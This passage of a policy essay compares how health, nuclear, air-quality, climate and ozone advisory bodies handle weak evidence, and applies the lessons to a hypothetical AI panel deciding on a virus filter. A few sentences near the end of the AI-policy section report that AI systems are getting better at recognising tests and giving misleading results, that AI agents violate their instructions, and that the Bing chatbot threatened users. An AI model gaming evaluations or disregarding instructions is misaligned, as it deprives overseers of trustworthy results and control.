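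The Task Force issued an I statement on lung cancer screening in 2004 and replaced it with a grade after a large trial. The National Lung Screening Trial, which had begun enrolling people in 2002, assigned about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to annual CT scans or chest X-rays for three years. Results published in 2011 showed that lung cancer deaths were 20 per cent lower in the CT group. In December 2013, the Task Force gave annual CT screening a B for people aged 55 to 80 who had smoked heavily and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years.

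Anyone who read the 2004 I statement as a finding that scans did not work was therefore mistaken. But the doctors' worry about false alarms was justified, since about 96 per cent of the suspicious CT results in the trial were not cancer. The I statement did not prompt the trial, which was already under way. The statement correctly described what was known in 2004, and the Task Force was able to change its advice when the results arrived.

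Other topics continue to be rated I, for insufficient evidence. Routine skin examination for cancer received an I in 2009 and again in 2023. The Task Force aims to update each topic every five years but does not always do so, according to the think tank Third Way. USPSTF (2024) reported more than 89 topics in its portfolio and eight final statements in the past year. At that rate, covering every topic would take about eleven years. An AI panel with a similar backlog would still be abstaining on models that were no longer in use.

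### GRADE's reasons for making no recommendation

Health panels that use GRADE abstain less readily. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, a companion paper to the one on head-to-toe scans, encourage panels to make a recommendation wherever possible, even if it has to be a weak one. Whether this is wise is a separate question, but they recognise three reasons why a panel may decline:

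- **The evidence is too weak.** The panel has so little confidence in the estimated effects that any recommendation would be speculation.
- **The balance is too close.** The panel may know the effects fairly well, but the benefits and drawbacks are nearly equal, and it does not know enough about costs or about what patients value to choose between them.
- **Individuals would react too differently.** The options have such different drawbacks that it makes little sense to speak of a typical patient.

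Andrews and colleagues illustrate the last reason with thalassaemia major, a severe inherited blood disease. A transplant may cure an adult but carries a risk of early death of about 33 per cent. The alternative is continued transfusions and drugs, with lasting illness and an uncertain future. The only sensible recommendation may be that doctor and patient discuss the choice. Andrews and colleagues add that panels should not use this reason merely because patients will choose differently, since that is true of every weak recommendation.

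A panel that abstains should state whether the evidence was too weak or the benefits and harms too closely balanced, because the remedies differ. More trials could fix weak evidence about the virus filter. If the panel already knew how many dangerous and legitimate requests the filter blocks and still could not choose, the government would need to decide how much it values blocking the dangerous requests compared with allowing the legitimate ones.

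The Task Force once had separate labels for these two cases. In the older scheme in USPSTF's *Standard Recommendation Language*, an I meant insufficient evidence, while a C meant no recommendation because the balance of benefits and harms was too close. A C now means doctors should offer the service selectively, so anyone comparing grades from different decades has to check which definition applied.

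*The Semmelweis Framework*, a later guide to writing guidelines, goes further by requiring a panel that makes no recommendation to say so openly and give the reason, such as inconclusive evidence, no evidence or no consensus among members. Listing lack of consensus separately is helpful because a panel could otherwise present its own disagreement as a fault in the research.

Panels may also be tempted to present thin evidence under another name. *GRADE Good Practice Statements* objects to panels that start on a recommendation, find little direct evidence and then relabel the result as some other kind of advice. It would normally expect a conditional recommendation with a low or very low evidence grade. When the evidence cannot support a recommendation, the *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, on a form of acute lung failure, instead describes what doctors currently do in an "In our practice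 statement". The guideline warns readers not to treat this as a recommendation, but busy readers may well do so anyway, since a description of normal practice in an official guideline looks much like approval.

### "Only in research"

Some treatments are promising but have serious harms or costs and too little evidence of benefit. Rejecting them could discourage further study, while recommending them could spread a harmful treatment and make it hard to recruit patients for trials. Andrews and colleagues mention diethylstilbestrol, a drug doctors once gave women to prevent miscarriage. It later caused cancers and infertility in some of the women's children.

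A panel can avoid both problems by recommending the treatment only within research. Andrews and colleagues set three conditions: there is too little evidence to recommend general use, further research has a good chance of reducing the uncertainty, and the research is worth its cost. The panel should also specify the research questions and the outcomes to be measured. It may add a strong recommendation against using the treatment outside a study.

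Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments, has long had an "only in research" category. In 2000, it advised surgeons to perform keyhole operations for bowel cancer only as part of a randomised trial. In 2006, after trials had produced results, NICE recommended the technique as an alternative to open surgery, provided the surgeon was suitably trained. Between those decisions, hospitals had a clear rule and patients could still get the operation by joining a trial.

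"Only in research" is therefore stricter than an I statement, which leaves each doctor free to offer the service. It would suit the unfiltered model, since a developer can limit access to selected users and record what they do. A panel could advise the government to allow access only for vetted biologists in a study that measured how much the filter had slowed their work. If nobody runs the study, however, this advice amounts to an indefinite ban.

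### "Not classifiable"

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, assesses whether substances and activities can cause cancer, but does not advise governments on what to do about them. It places agents that cause cancer in humans in Group 1, those that probably do in Group 2A and those that possibly do in Group 2B. About 500 agents are in Group 3, "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans". Under IARC's rules, Group 3 means that an agent's potential to cause cancer is unknown and that there are significant gaps in the research, not that the agent is safe.

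IARC's Group 3 label covers very different situations. Some agents are in Group 3 because hardly anyone has studied them, but IARC moved coffee there from Group 2B in 2016 after reviewing more than 1,000 studies. IARC used to have a Group 4 for agents that probably do not cause cancer, but it held only one substance, and IARC abolished it in 2019. Its experts may now add a sentence to a Group 3 classification to say that an agent is well studied and shows no sign of causing cancer.

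That sentence can be lost when a newspaper or company reports only the group number. An AI panel that classified models by danger would have the same problem if it put an untested model in the same category as one that had passed a year of hard testing. It could easily avoid this by giving the two separate labels.

### How readers understand an abstention

Readers may take "insufficient evidence" to mean "does not work" or, for a hazard, "is safe". *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development* cites an explicit warning against the first mistake. It is unclear how often people make it, because research on the wording of medical advice has mostly looked at other phrases.

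Andrews and colleagues describe a randomised trial of three ways to word strong and weak recommendations, such as "we recommend" and "we suggest", none of which was clearly better at conveying the strength. *Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries about common terms for evidence and recommendations, and notes that there is still no agreed way to put the strength of evidence into words. Neither study measured how many readers mistake an abstention for a negative finding. Petitti and colleagues report that doctors were frustrated by how often the Task Force found the evidence insufficient, but they do not report what doctors took that finding to mean.

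If an advisory body abstains and offers nothing else, the people it advises may fall back on habit. One clinician interviewed for *Intra-articular corticosteroid injections for osteoarthritis* complained that NICE allowed steroid injections but did not say which drug or dose was best. The clinician had seen colleagues give 80 milligrams in weight-bearing joints but usually gave 40 because of earlier training, and was not sure that this was right. One interview cannot show how common it is to rely on habit in this way.

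Under the Affordable Care Act, most private insurers must cover services graded A or B without charging the patient. They have no such duty for services graded I, so in this respect an I has the same effect as a D. The Act does distinguish the two grades in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, where it allows the health secretary to stop payment for certain preventive services graded D but not for those graded I. A government that attaches legal consequences to an AI panel's findings should therefore decide explicitly what follows from an abstention. Otherwise an abstention may accidentally have the legal effect of approval or refusal.

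The panel could also test its wording before publication. It could show a draft to a few dozen officials and journalists, ask them whether the panel considers the model safe, dangerous or neither, and rewrite the draft if many answer "safe" or "dangerous". This would take a day or two and give the panel evidence of how readers interpret its wording, which the medical panels seem to lack.

### What a usable abstention contains

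Taken together, these practices suggest five things that an official needs from an abstention.

A panel that abstains should say whether the evidence is missing, poor or conflicting, whether the balance is too close, or whether members could not agree. It should also say what it does know. For example, it might be sure that skilled testers can get past a safety filter but unsure whether novices can.

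When the evidence is insufficient, the body should describe what is missing specifically enough for someone to design the study. For example, it could call for a comparison of novices using the filtered model, the unfiltered model and a search engine on a harmless laboratory task, rather than for "more research on biological risk".

NIH can pass the Task Force's evidence gaps to the researchers it funds, but an AI panel often needs evidence that only the developer has, or a test that only a government institute may run. The panel should therefore name the developer or institute that could provide what is missing. The experts who advise on the ozone treaty do something similar when they mark a request "unable to assess" and ask the government that sent it for more information.

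When a panel finds the evidence insufficient, it should state what will happen by default if the official does not act. A doctor who does nothing after an I statement (a finding of insufficient evidence) leaves a healthy person unscreened, but an official who does nothing about an AI model may leave it on sale to millions of people. The panel need not endorse the default, but the official should not have to work it out from the law.

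A body that finds the evidence insufficient can say when it will review the question. A calendar date keeps the question from being neglected, and an event can bring the review forward. SAGE relied on events in 2019, when it named the HPV trials it was waiting for. An AI panel could set a date a few months ahead and reopen the question sooner if results from the missing test arrive or the developer releases a more capable model.

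## When is it better to abstain than to advise on weak evidence?

An official who receives an abstention, however well written, still has to decide without the panel's opinion. Specialists in health guidelines disagree about whether panels should leave officials in that position.

### The case for abstaining

People follow an expert panel partly because it has usually been right. If it recommends something on weak evidence and later has to reverse itself, they may discount its next recommendation, even if the evidence for that one is excellent. If a panel admits when it doesn't know, readers can also assume that it has good grounds for the advice it does give.

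Advice based on weak evidence can be hard to undo. Once an official panel recommends a treatment, hospitals train staff to give it, and care may become more uniform without getting any better. Recruiting patients for trials also becomes harder. AI rules could become similarly hard to change. If a government required a particular safety test, developers would plan their releases around it and testing firms would sell it, and both might resist a better test.

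Bretthauer and Kalager (2018), in *When no guideline recommendation is the best recommendation*, argue that the habit of answering every question may hold back new knowledge. They want panels to have the courage to make no recommendation when the evidence is weak, and think this could prompt important research. They may be right, although the Task Force's abstention on lung cancer screening did not prompt the decisive trial.

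### The case for advising anyway

If the panel abstains, somebody else will still make the decision, usually with less knowledge. Schünemann and colleagues point out that doctors rarely examine the evidence or weigh the trade-offs as thoroughly as a panel does. If the AI panel abstains on the virus filter, the minister may rely on the developer's own account of its tests. Or nobody may raise the matter again, and the unfiltered model will go on sale by default.

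Doctors seem to want advice even when the evidence is weak. In one randomised trial that presented more than 500 clinicians with such cases, over 80 per cent preferred to receive a recommendation. This preference doesn't show that a recommendation would have improved their treatment of patients.

Readers may also misread an abstention. An international committee on resuscitation made no recommendation about giving drugs to prevent abnormal heart rhythms after a successfully treated cardiac arrest. A doctor could easily take this as advice against the drugs. Yet in a study of 1,721 patients, those given lidocaine, one of these drugs, had fewer repeat arrests and survived more often. The evidence was weak because the study was observational, but it might have supported a conditional recommendation. Conversely, a panel that merely listed stem cells as an option for Parkinson's disease could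 encourage clinics to offer them. Only two small trials, with 74 patients between them, have tested the treatment, and two patients in one of them had major bleeding in the brain.

Advice based on weak evidence does not always stop research, either. In 2013, WHO conditionally recommended bedaquiline, a new treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, based on trial data from 132 patients. The drug appeared to raise the cure rate by 26 percentage points, but it also appeared to raise the death rate by 10 points. The second estimate rested on only ten deaths. WHO explained this difficulty and asked for more studies. Three years later, it updated the advice with data from thousands of patients. This is only one case, but it suggests that a panel can advise and direct research at the same time.

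### Chow's rule

In decision theory, a decision-maker should abstain when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. This rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters, and *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites his papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose misreading a character counts as a loss of 1, and passing a doubtful one to a human reader counts as a loss of 0.2. The machine should then answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure.

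When a question has two possible answers, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time. So if abstaining is at least half as bad as a mistake, an advisory body has no reason to abstain, however uncertain the answer is.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a penalty for abstaining that can vary from case to case, and an advisory panel needs this version. A human can usually read a character that a recognition machine rejects, but a question that a panel rejects goes back to an official who understands it less well. The penalty therefore depends on what that official will do, which in practice is often to follow the default.

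### A worked example

Suppose that requiring the virus filter costs society 5 units and prevents all the harm it targets. There is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. If it is real and there is no filter, the harm is 100 units, so the expected loss without the filter is 10 units.

| What the panel does | What follows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the filter | The government requires it | 5 |
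| Recommends against the filter | The government does not require it | 10 |
| Abstains, and the default is no filter | The model stays unfiltered | 10 |
| Abstains, and the filter is already in force | The filter stays | 5 |
| Asks the government to wait for a decisive study | The government requires the filter only if the danger proves real | 0.1 × (100*f* + 5) |

The best answer has an expected loss of 5. If the default is no filter, abstaining has an expected loss of 10, so under Chow's rule the panel should advise. If the filter is already in force, abstaining also has an expected loss of 5, and the two options are equally good. On its own, abstaining cannot beat the best answer here, because it only leads to an outcome the panel could have recommended. It is better only if it brings some further benefit, such as protecting the panel's credibility or allowing time for a study.

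Abstaining to protect the panel's credibility makes sense only if that credibility is worth a good deal. Suppose the panel recommends the filter and loses trust if the danger turns out not to be real, which happens 90 per cent of the time. If the default is no filter, abstaining is better only when that loss of trust is valued at more than about 5.6, which is more than the filter itself costs. The threshold would be higher if the panel also lost trust by abstaining before a disaster.

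Time for a study is often worth more. In the last row of the table, *f* is the share of the harm that falls during the wait. If the danger is real, society suffers that share and then pays 5 for the filter; otherwise it pays nothing. When a fifth of the harm falls during the wait, waiting costs 2.5 on average, half as much as acting now. When half of it does, waiting costs 5.5. Waiting is better than acting now only if *f* is below 0.45.

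For a gradual harm, such as people losing a skill because they rely on AI, *f* may be small. An outbreak could come all at once, in which case *f* is the chance that it comes before the study ends. An advisory body could therefore give opposite advice depending on whether the study takes three months or three years.

The government could also require the filter while the study runs. Suppose the filter's cost builds up evenly over time and the study takes a fifth of the period. The filter costs 1 during the study and has a 10 per cent chance of being needed afterwards, at a further cost of 4, so the expected total is 1.4. Waiting without the filter would cost 2.4 on the same basis. The temporary rule is therefore better if the government would lift an unnecessary filter after the study, but if there were more than about a 28 per cent chance that it would keep one for good, waiting without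 a filter would cost less. A clause that ends the rule on a fixed date reduces this risk, and may be worth more than a slightly better estimate of the danger.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The filter prevents all the harm. If it prevented only half, requiring it would cost 10 in total, the same as doing nothing.
- The filter works as well after the study as before it. A developer cannot add one to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.
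- The study is free, always gives the right answer and actually takes place. If it cost 2, waiting would beat acting now only for *f* below 0.25.
- The government follows the panel's advice, and keeps to the default if the panel abstains.
- Only average losses matter. A government that especially fears disasters, or regards some deaths as beyond price, would take the precaution sooner.
- Everyone accepts the 10 per cent.

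### When the probability is disputed

The last assumption is the least realistic for AI. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule gives the best result only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. But a panel may not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that knowing which side of the threshold a probability lies on is enough. In the example, the filter is worth using if the chance of real danger is above 5 per cent. Members who put the chance at 6 and 40 per cent can both support the filter without resolving their disagreement, but members who put it at 2 and 20 per cent cannot, because their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

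| Chance that the danger is real | Loss without the filter | Loss with the filter | Waiting is best if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 0.05 |

People who think the danger is more likely should be less willing to wait for a study. This may explain why arguments about AI risk so often turn into arguments about timing. Two members could agree on how long a study would take and how soon the harm would arrive, but still disagree about whether there is time for the study because one thinks the harm is more likely.

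The government can choose without agreeing on a probability by comparing the worst regret of each option. Suppose the estimates run from 1 to 20 per cent. If the government requires the filter and the low estimate is right, it loses 4 more than it had to. If it does not require the filter and the high estimate is right, it loses 15 more. Requiring the filter therefore has the smaller worst regret. But this method gives a lot of power to whoever names the most extreme figure, so the panel would have to ask what evidence supports each estimate.

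A panel that remains divided could still publish a threshold for action, such as "Require the filter if you think the chance of real danger is above 5 per cent." This is much more useful to a minister than a statement that members disagree, even though it is not a recommendation.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE recommends giving weak advice rather than none, but this works only if panels label the advice as weak, and WHO's record on this is discouraging. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covered 116 guidelines from 2007 to 2012, of which 43 graded both the evidence and the recommendations. In those 43, 160 of the 289 strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty.

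Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, then examined whether the 160 strong recommendations were justified. They judged that only 25 fitted GRADE's exceptions and that 73 should have been conditional. For another 33, the panel had graded its evidence too harshly, and the remaining 29 were statements of good practice. Labelling therefore explains part of the mismatch, but nearly half of the recommendations were stronger than they should have been. Bretthauer and Kalager could fairly use this as an argument for abstention, since a panel that must always recommend something may also overstate its confidence.

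GRADE discourages strong recommendations on weak evidence but accepts them in five situations. Schünemann and colleagues describe these as cases where the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* gives an example of each.

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to life, with weak evidence that a treatment helps | Oseltamivir for avian influenza, based on its effect in seasonal influenza | For the drug |
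| Uncertain benefit, but well-established harm | Azathioprine and a steroid for a disease that scars the lungs | Against the drugs |
| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, and one is clearly less harmful | Clearing a stomach infection instead of using radiotherapy for a type of early lymphoma | For the less harmful option |
| Good evidence that two options work equally well, and weak evidence that one is more harmful | Certain newer blood thinners in pregnancy | Against the riskier option |
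| Weak evidence of a possible catastrophe | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against the treatment |

Public health panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence in urgent cases. *Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* describes guidance on meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can kill within a day. The panel made four strong recommendations, including one based on very low-quality evidence.

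The fifth situation resembles the precautionary argument about AI, that a government should guard against a possible catastrophe before anyone has proved it will happen. Schünemann and colleagues describe a treatment with well-established but modest benefits and weak evidence of catastrophic harm. Releasing the model without its filter might fit if the main benefit were to save vaccine researchers some time. MAGICapp's broader version of the exception allows for benefits of any size, which seems too permissive for AI because someone can imagine a catastrophe from almost any powerful technology. At the least, the panel should explain how the harm would come about and what evidence there is for each step.

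Whether a precaution is low-regret also depends on its cost. In the worked example, requiring an unnecessary filter wastes 5 units, while omitting a necessary one could cost 95 units more than requiring it. A government that compared only those two figures would require the filter even at a 1 per cent chance of danger, when the filter costs five times the loss it prevents on average. The precautionary argument is therefore strongest for cheap measures that the government can reverse, and much weaker for a permanent ban on a useful model.

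### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) emphasizes the danger of waiting, because the evidence may arrive too late for the decisions that need it. In the terms of the example, both reports raise the concern that *f* is large, but the Safety Report gives equal weight to the danger that a bad rule will be hard to remove.

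Lock-in is the best argument available to people who fear premature rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing regulation only once people understand the "marginal risks" of AI, the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several of the state's members of Congress opposed an AI safety bill partly because nobody had observed the harms it was meant to prevent. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of disaster from very advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against.

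One could reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that a government that does nothing also relies on an estimate. In the example, it is acting as if the chance is below 5 per cent. They could answer that an invented number makes a guess look more reliable than it is, and that it is better to choose measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Governments might never meet Casado's condition without rules that require disclosure, because developers hold much of the evidence on marginal risk. Some of the harms are also already happening. The United Nations report mentions documented cases of criminals using AI in cyberattacks and growing evidence that AI agents violate their instructions. The sceptics' objection is stronger for the virus filter, where the evidence is still mostly indirect.

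Casper and colleagues argue that a government that demands too much evidence before it regulates will find it harder to get any. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

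Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on unfiltered models, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process goals, including a register of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, none fully required independent risk assessments.

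Critics can reply that paperwork is a burden and that governments may later use the information to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers had already promised to do much of this, and that new information would lead to stricter rules only if it persuaded people. Their answer is convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for a costly outside assessment of every model. The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but a government still has to judge whether a particular demand is reasonable.

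Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found their plan too vague and criticised them for not disclosing five authors' ties to industry. In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a more specific proposal and listed industry ties. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require developers to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also favour defences that help whether or not AI is involved. For biological weapons, these could include controls on the suppliers of materials.

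The two camps now largely agree on measures that produce evidence, but they disagree about what to do with strict rules in the meantime. Bommasani's group suggests "if-then" protocols, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about when a model will be able to help novices make a virus could still agree on what should happen then. The best objection is that the plan depends on a test that detects the danger in time. The UN panel warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results.

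A standing panel can abstain on one part of a question and advise on another. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to US agencies, distinguishes "issue advocates", who narrow the choice towards one policy, from "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. A panel could act as an honest broker on a permanent requirement for the virus filter by abstaining and publishing the probability above which the filter is worthwhile. On the same evidence, it could firmly recommend that the developer be required to keep the filter for six months, pay for an independent study with novices and report any misuse, and that this requirement lapse unless the government renews it.

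## How do standing advisory bodies work outside health?

Vaccine committees mostly judge products that thousands of people have already received in trials. An AI panel would often judge a new design from the developer's documents, before anyone knew how it behaved in use. Advisers on nuclear reactors routinely judge designs this way. The bodies that advise on air quality, carbon budgets, the ozone layer and climate science have dealt with other problems an AI panel would face, such as ministers who ignore advice and applicants who leave out facts the panel needs.

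### Reactor safety

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has up to 15 members and advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) traces the committee's legal position to a dispute in 1956. A group of electricity companies had applied to build a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. The committee said in an internal report that the application did not contain enough information to show whether the reactor would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors at the time, gave the companies a conditional permit anyway.

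Congress responded with a 1957 law that required the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor and made its reports public, except for classified parts. The Michigan reactor, Fermi 1, went ahead. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium coolant, and part of the core melted. The committee had not predicted this accident, but its statement that it could not tell whether the reactor was safe seems a fair account of what anyone knew in 1956.

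Today the NRC's staff first check a design against the regulations and draft a safety evaluation. The committee then reviews the design as a whole, looking for problems that a rule-by-rule check could miss. Subcommittees usually go through the details. The full committee, which meets about ten times a year, sends its conclusions to the commissioners in a public letter. It expresses doubt in ordinary words rather than evidence grades, and members who disagree can attach signed comments.

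If the letter recommends a change, the NRC's staff explain in a published reply what they will do or why they think no change is needed. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement. The committee also sees designs that companies want to keep secret. According to Bowen and colleagues, about 55 per cent of its meetings over four recent fiscal years were fully open and 7 per cent were fully closed. The other 38 per cent began in public and continued in private so that members could discuss the company's proprietary information.

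The committee's letter on NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, led to a second review of its reactor design. NuScale applied for certification in December 2016, and by 2020 the committee had discussed the design at 40 meetings and written 27 reports on it. In its 2020 safety report, the committee concluded that the reactor could operate without undue risk to the public, but it listed several unresolved issues and asked to examine them again later. One concerned boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. In some accidents, steam could condense into water with little boron, and if that water flowed into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

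In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version, with 77 megawatts per module instead of 50. The committee found that the company had changed the design in ways that dealt with the boron problem and other issues on its list, and had supplied test results for certain valves. It recommended approval, which the NRC gave in May 2025. NuScale may have had other reasons for some of the changes, but the committee had identified the issues early enough for the company to fix them before anyone built the reactor.

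When a design resembles an earlier one, the committee concentrates on the differences. Westinghouse's AP1000 was an enlarged version of the AP600, which the committee had reviewed in 1998. Most of the committee's earlier findings still applied, so it asked for more analysis only where the changes mattered. Kairos Power's two Hermes reactors share a design type, and subcommittees spent about 53 hours on the first and 19 on the second.

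Critics complain that the committee delays licences. For eight projects licensed since 2000, Bowen and colleagues calculate that an average of 2.5 months passed between the staff's draft evaluation and the committee's report, out of 85 months in total. One of those colleagues, Meserve, is a former chairman of the NRC, so the estimate comes partly from an insider, but anyone can check it against the public dates of the documents. The committee cost $5.4 million in 2023 and produced 22 reports, or about $245,000 each. This excludes the time that applicants and NRC staff spent preparing for meetings and answering questions, which may have cost as much again.

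### The 2025 order on the reactor committee

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to cut the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) "to the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations" (Federal Register, 2025). He also ordered that the committee focus on truly novel issues in licensing cases. Before the order, the NRC had listed four purposes for the committee, including reviewing licence renewals and general safety questions that the committee raised itself. The NRC now describes the statutory minimum as reviews of new reactors and proposed safety standards, and the commissioners may refer other work to the committee. If the NRC keeps strictly to that minimum, the committee could no longer raise a problem that the NRC had overlooked.

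The committee has continued to work. In September 2025 it held a public meeting about the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had closed in 2022 and whose owner wanted to restart it. No closed American nuclear plant had restarted before. Cracks had appeared in its steam generator tubes, and local people phoned in with their worries. The committee judged the restart plan sound, advised the NRC's staff on how to handle the cracking, and said it would keep watching the plant during its first months of operation. At another meeting after the order, a speaker thanked the committee for concentrating on new technologies and working more efficiently, according to an NRC transcript.

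Bowen and colleagues agree that some reviews add little, especially for designs the NRC has already approved. They want Congress to let the committee decide whether to do such reviews. NRC's *Task V.C* describes an earlier plan, which the agency drew up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, to strengthen the committee by ending the compulsory reviews. Reviewing fewer cases can strengthen or weaken a committee, depending on whether its members or the government decide what to leave out.

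### Air quality

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) reviews the limits that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets for six common air pollutants. Congress created it in 1977. Its seven members include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. The Clean Air Act requires a review of each limit every five years, so nobody has to request the committee's advice. In practice the reviews often take longer.

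EPA staff write the evidence reviews, and CASAC criticises the drafts in public. Staff first write a science assessment, which places each suspected link between a pollutant and an illness in one of five categories, from "causal" to "not likely to be causal", including one for inadequate evidence. They then write a policy assessment, which sets out a range of limits the evidence could support. CASAC's seven members cannot cover every field, so the committee has usually worked with a larger panel of specialists on the pollutant, though the EPA has sometimes dismissed such panels. CASAC's letters to the head of the EPA normally include the members' individual comments.

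The EPA can reject CASAC's advice, but when it proposes a limit, the Clean Air Act requires it to summarise the committee's recommendations and explain any important departure from them. People who think the explanation is poor can challenge the final limit in court.

This happened after a review of fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In 2006 CASAC recommended lowering the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 13 or 14. Stephen Johnson, the head of the EPA, kept the limit at 15 because he considered the evidence of harm below that level too uncertain. CASAC wrote to him again to object, noting that 20 of the 22 members of its particle panel, including all seven members of CASAC itself, had supported the reduction. Several states and environmental groups sued. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had not adequately explained why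 a limit of 15 was low enough to protect the public, including vulnerable people such as children. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012.

The duty to explain therefore had some effect, but only after six years, during which the old limit still applied. A similar delay would make the same duty almost useless for an AI model that its developer replaces within months.

But in 2013 the same court upheld the EPA's health limit for ground-level ozone, which irritates the lungs. CASAC had recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, and in 2008 the EPA chose 0.075. One reason for the ruling was that CASAC had not made clear whether it based its range on a scientific finding that people would suffer harm above 0.070 or on a view about how much protection the public should have. The EPA would have needed good scientific reasons to reject a scientific finding, but it had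 more freedom to disagree about policy. An advisory body can make its findings harder to dismiss by stating them separately from its views about acceptable risk.

CASAC also publishes its members' disagreements. In 2022 most members recommended an annual particle limit of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic meter, while a minority preferred 10 to 11. From the two ranges, officials could see that all the members wanted a limit below the existing 12 but disagreed about how far below. The EPA chose 9 in 2024, although under the next administration it asked a court to strike that limit down.

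### Carbon budgets

Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the British government must set a legal cap on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years in advance. The Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each cap, known as a "carbon budget". The committee has a chair, five to eight other members from fields such as economics, engineering and climate science, and a permanent staff of analysts.

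The Act lists what the committee must consider, including climate science, technology, the economy, public finances, fuel poverty and energy supplies. The committee's analysts ask outsiders for evidence, commission research and model how quickly each part of the economy could cut emissions and at what cost. No trial could test a carbon budget, so the committee handles uncertainty mainly by comparing scenarios. For the sixth budget, which covers 2033 to 2037, it modelled several futures that differed in how far people changed their habits and how fast clean technology improved. It used them to build a middle path, and in December 2020 recommended a cap of 965 million tonnes. Parliament put that figure into law in June 2021.

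Scenarios show ministers which assumptions matter most, but not how likely each future is. The committee also publishes its advice as a single agreed text, without the individual comments that the American committees attach. Ministers can therefore tell more easily what the committee recommends, but have more trouble judging how sure its members are.

Every summer the committee reports to Parliament on whether the country is on course. In recent reports it has rated the government's plans for each sector, from credible to insufficient, and addressed recommendations to particular departments. Ministers must lay a response to the committee's points before Parliament by 15 October. If they set a carbon budget at a different level from the one the committee advised, they must publish their reasons.

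This duty to reply is broader than the EPA's because it covers things the government has failed to do as well as rules it has decided to make. It also has a deadline, and members of Parliament can question a minister whose answer is late or evasive. But ministers only have to answer, so they can accept a recommendation in principle and do nothing about it until the committee's next report.

### Exemptions from the ozone treaty

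The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One of them is methyl bromide, a gas that farmers and millers use to kill pests in soil and flour mills. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, but could ask for exemptions for critical uses. A country had to show that its users had no technically and economically feasible alternative, that they were limiting emissions, and that somebody was working on a replacement.

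The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of about 20 to 35 specialists, examines each request. It needs to know which pest the users want to control, how much land or storage space they plan to treat, at what dose, and how the best alternative performed in trials. A parent body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reviews the committee's findings and passes them to the member governments, which decide together. The panel's rules call for consensus, but its reports should also reflect minority views.

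In the first round, many requests lacked basic facts. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Critical Use Nominations* (2004) describes the four categories that the committee used in October 2003:

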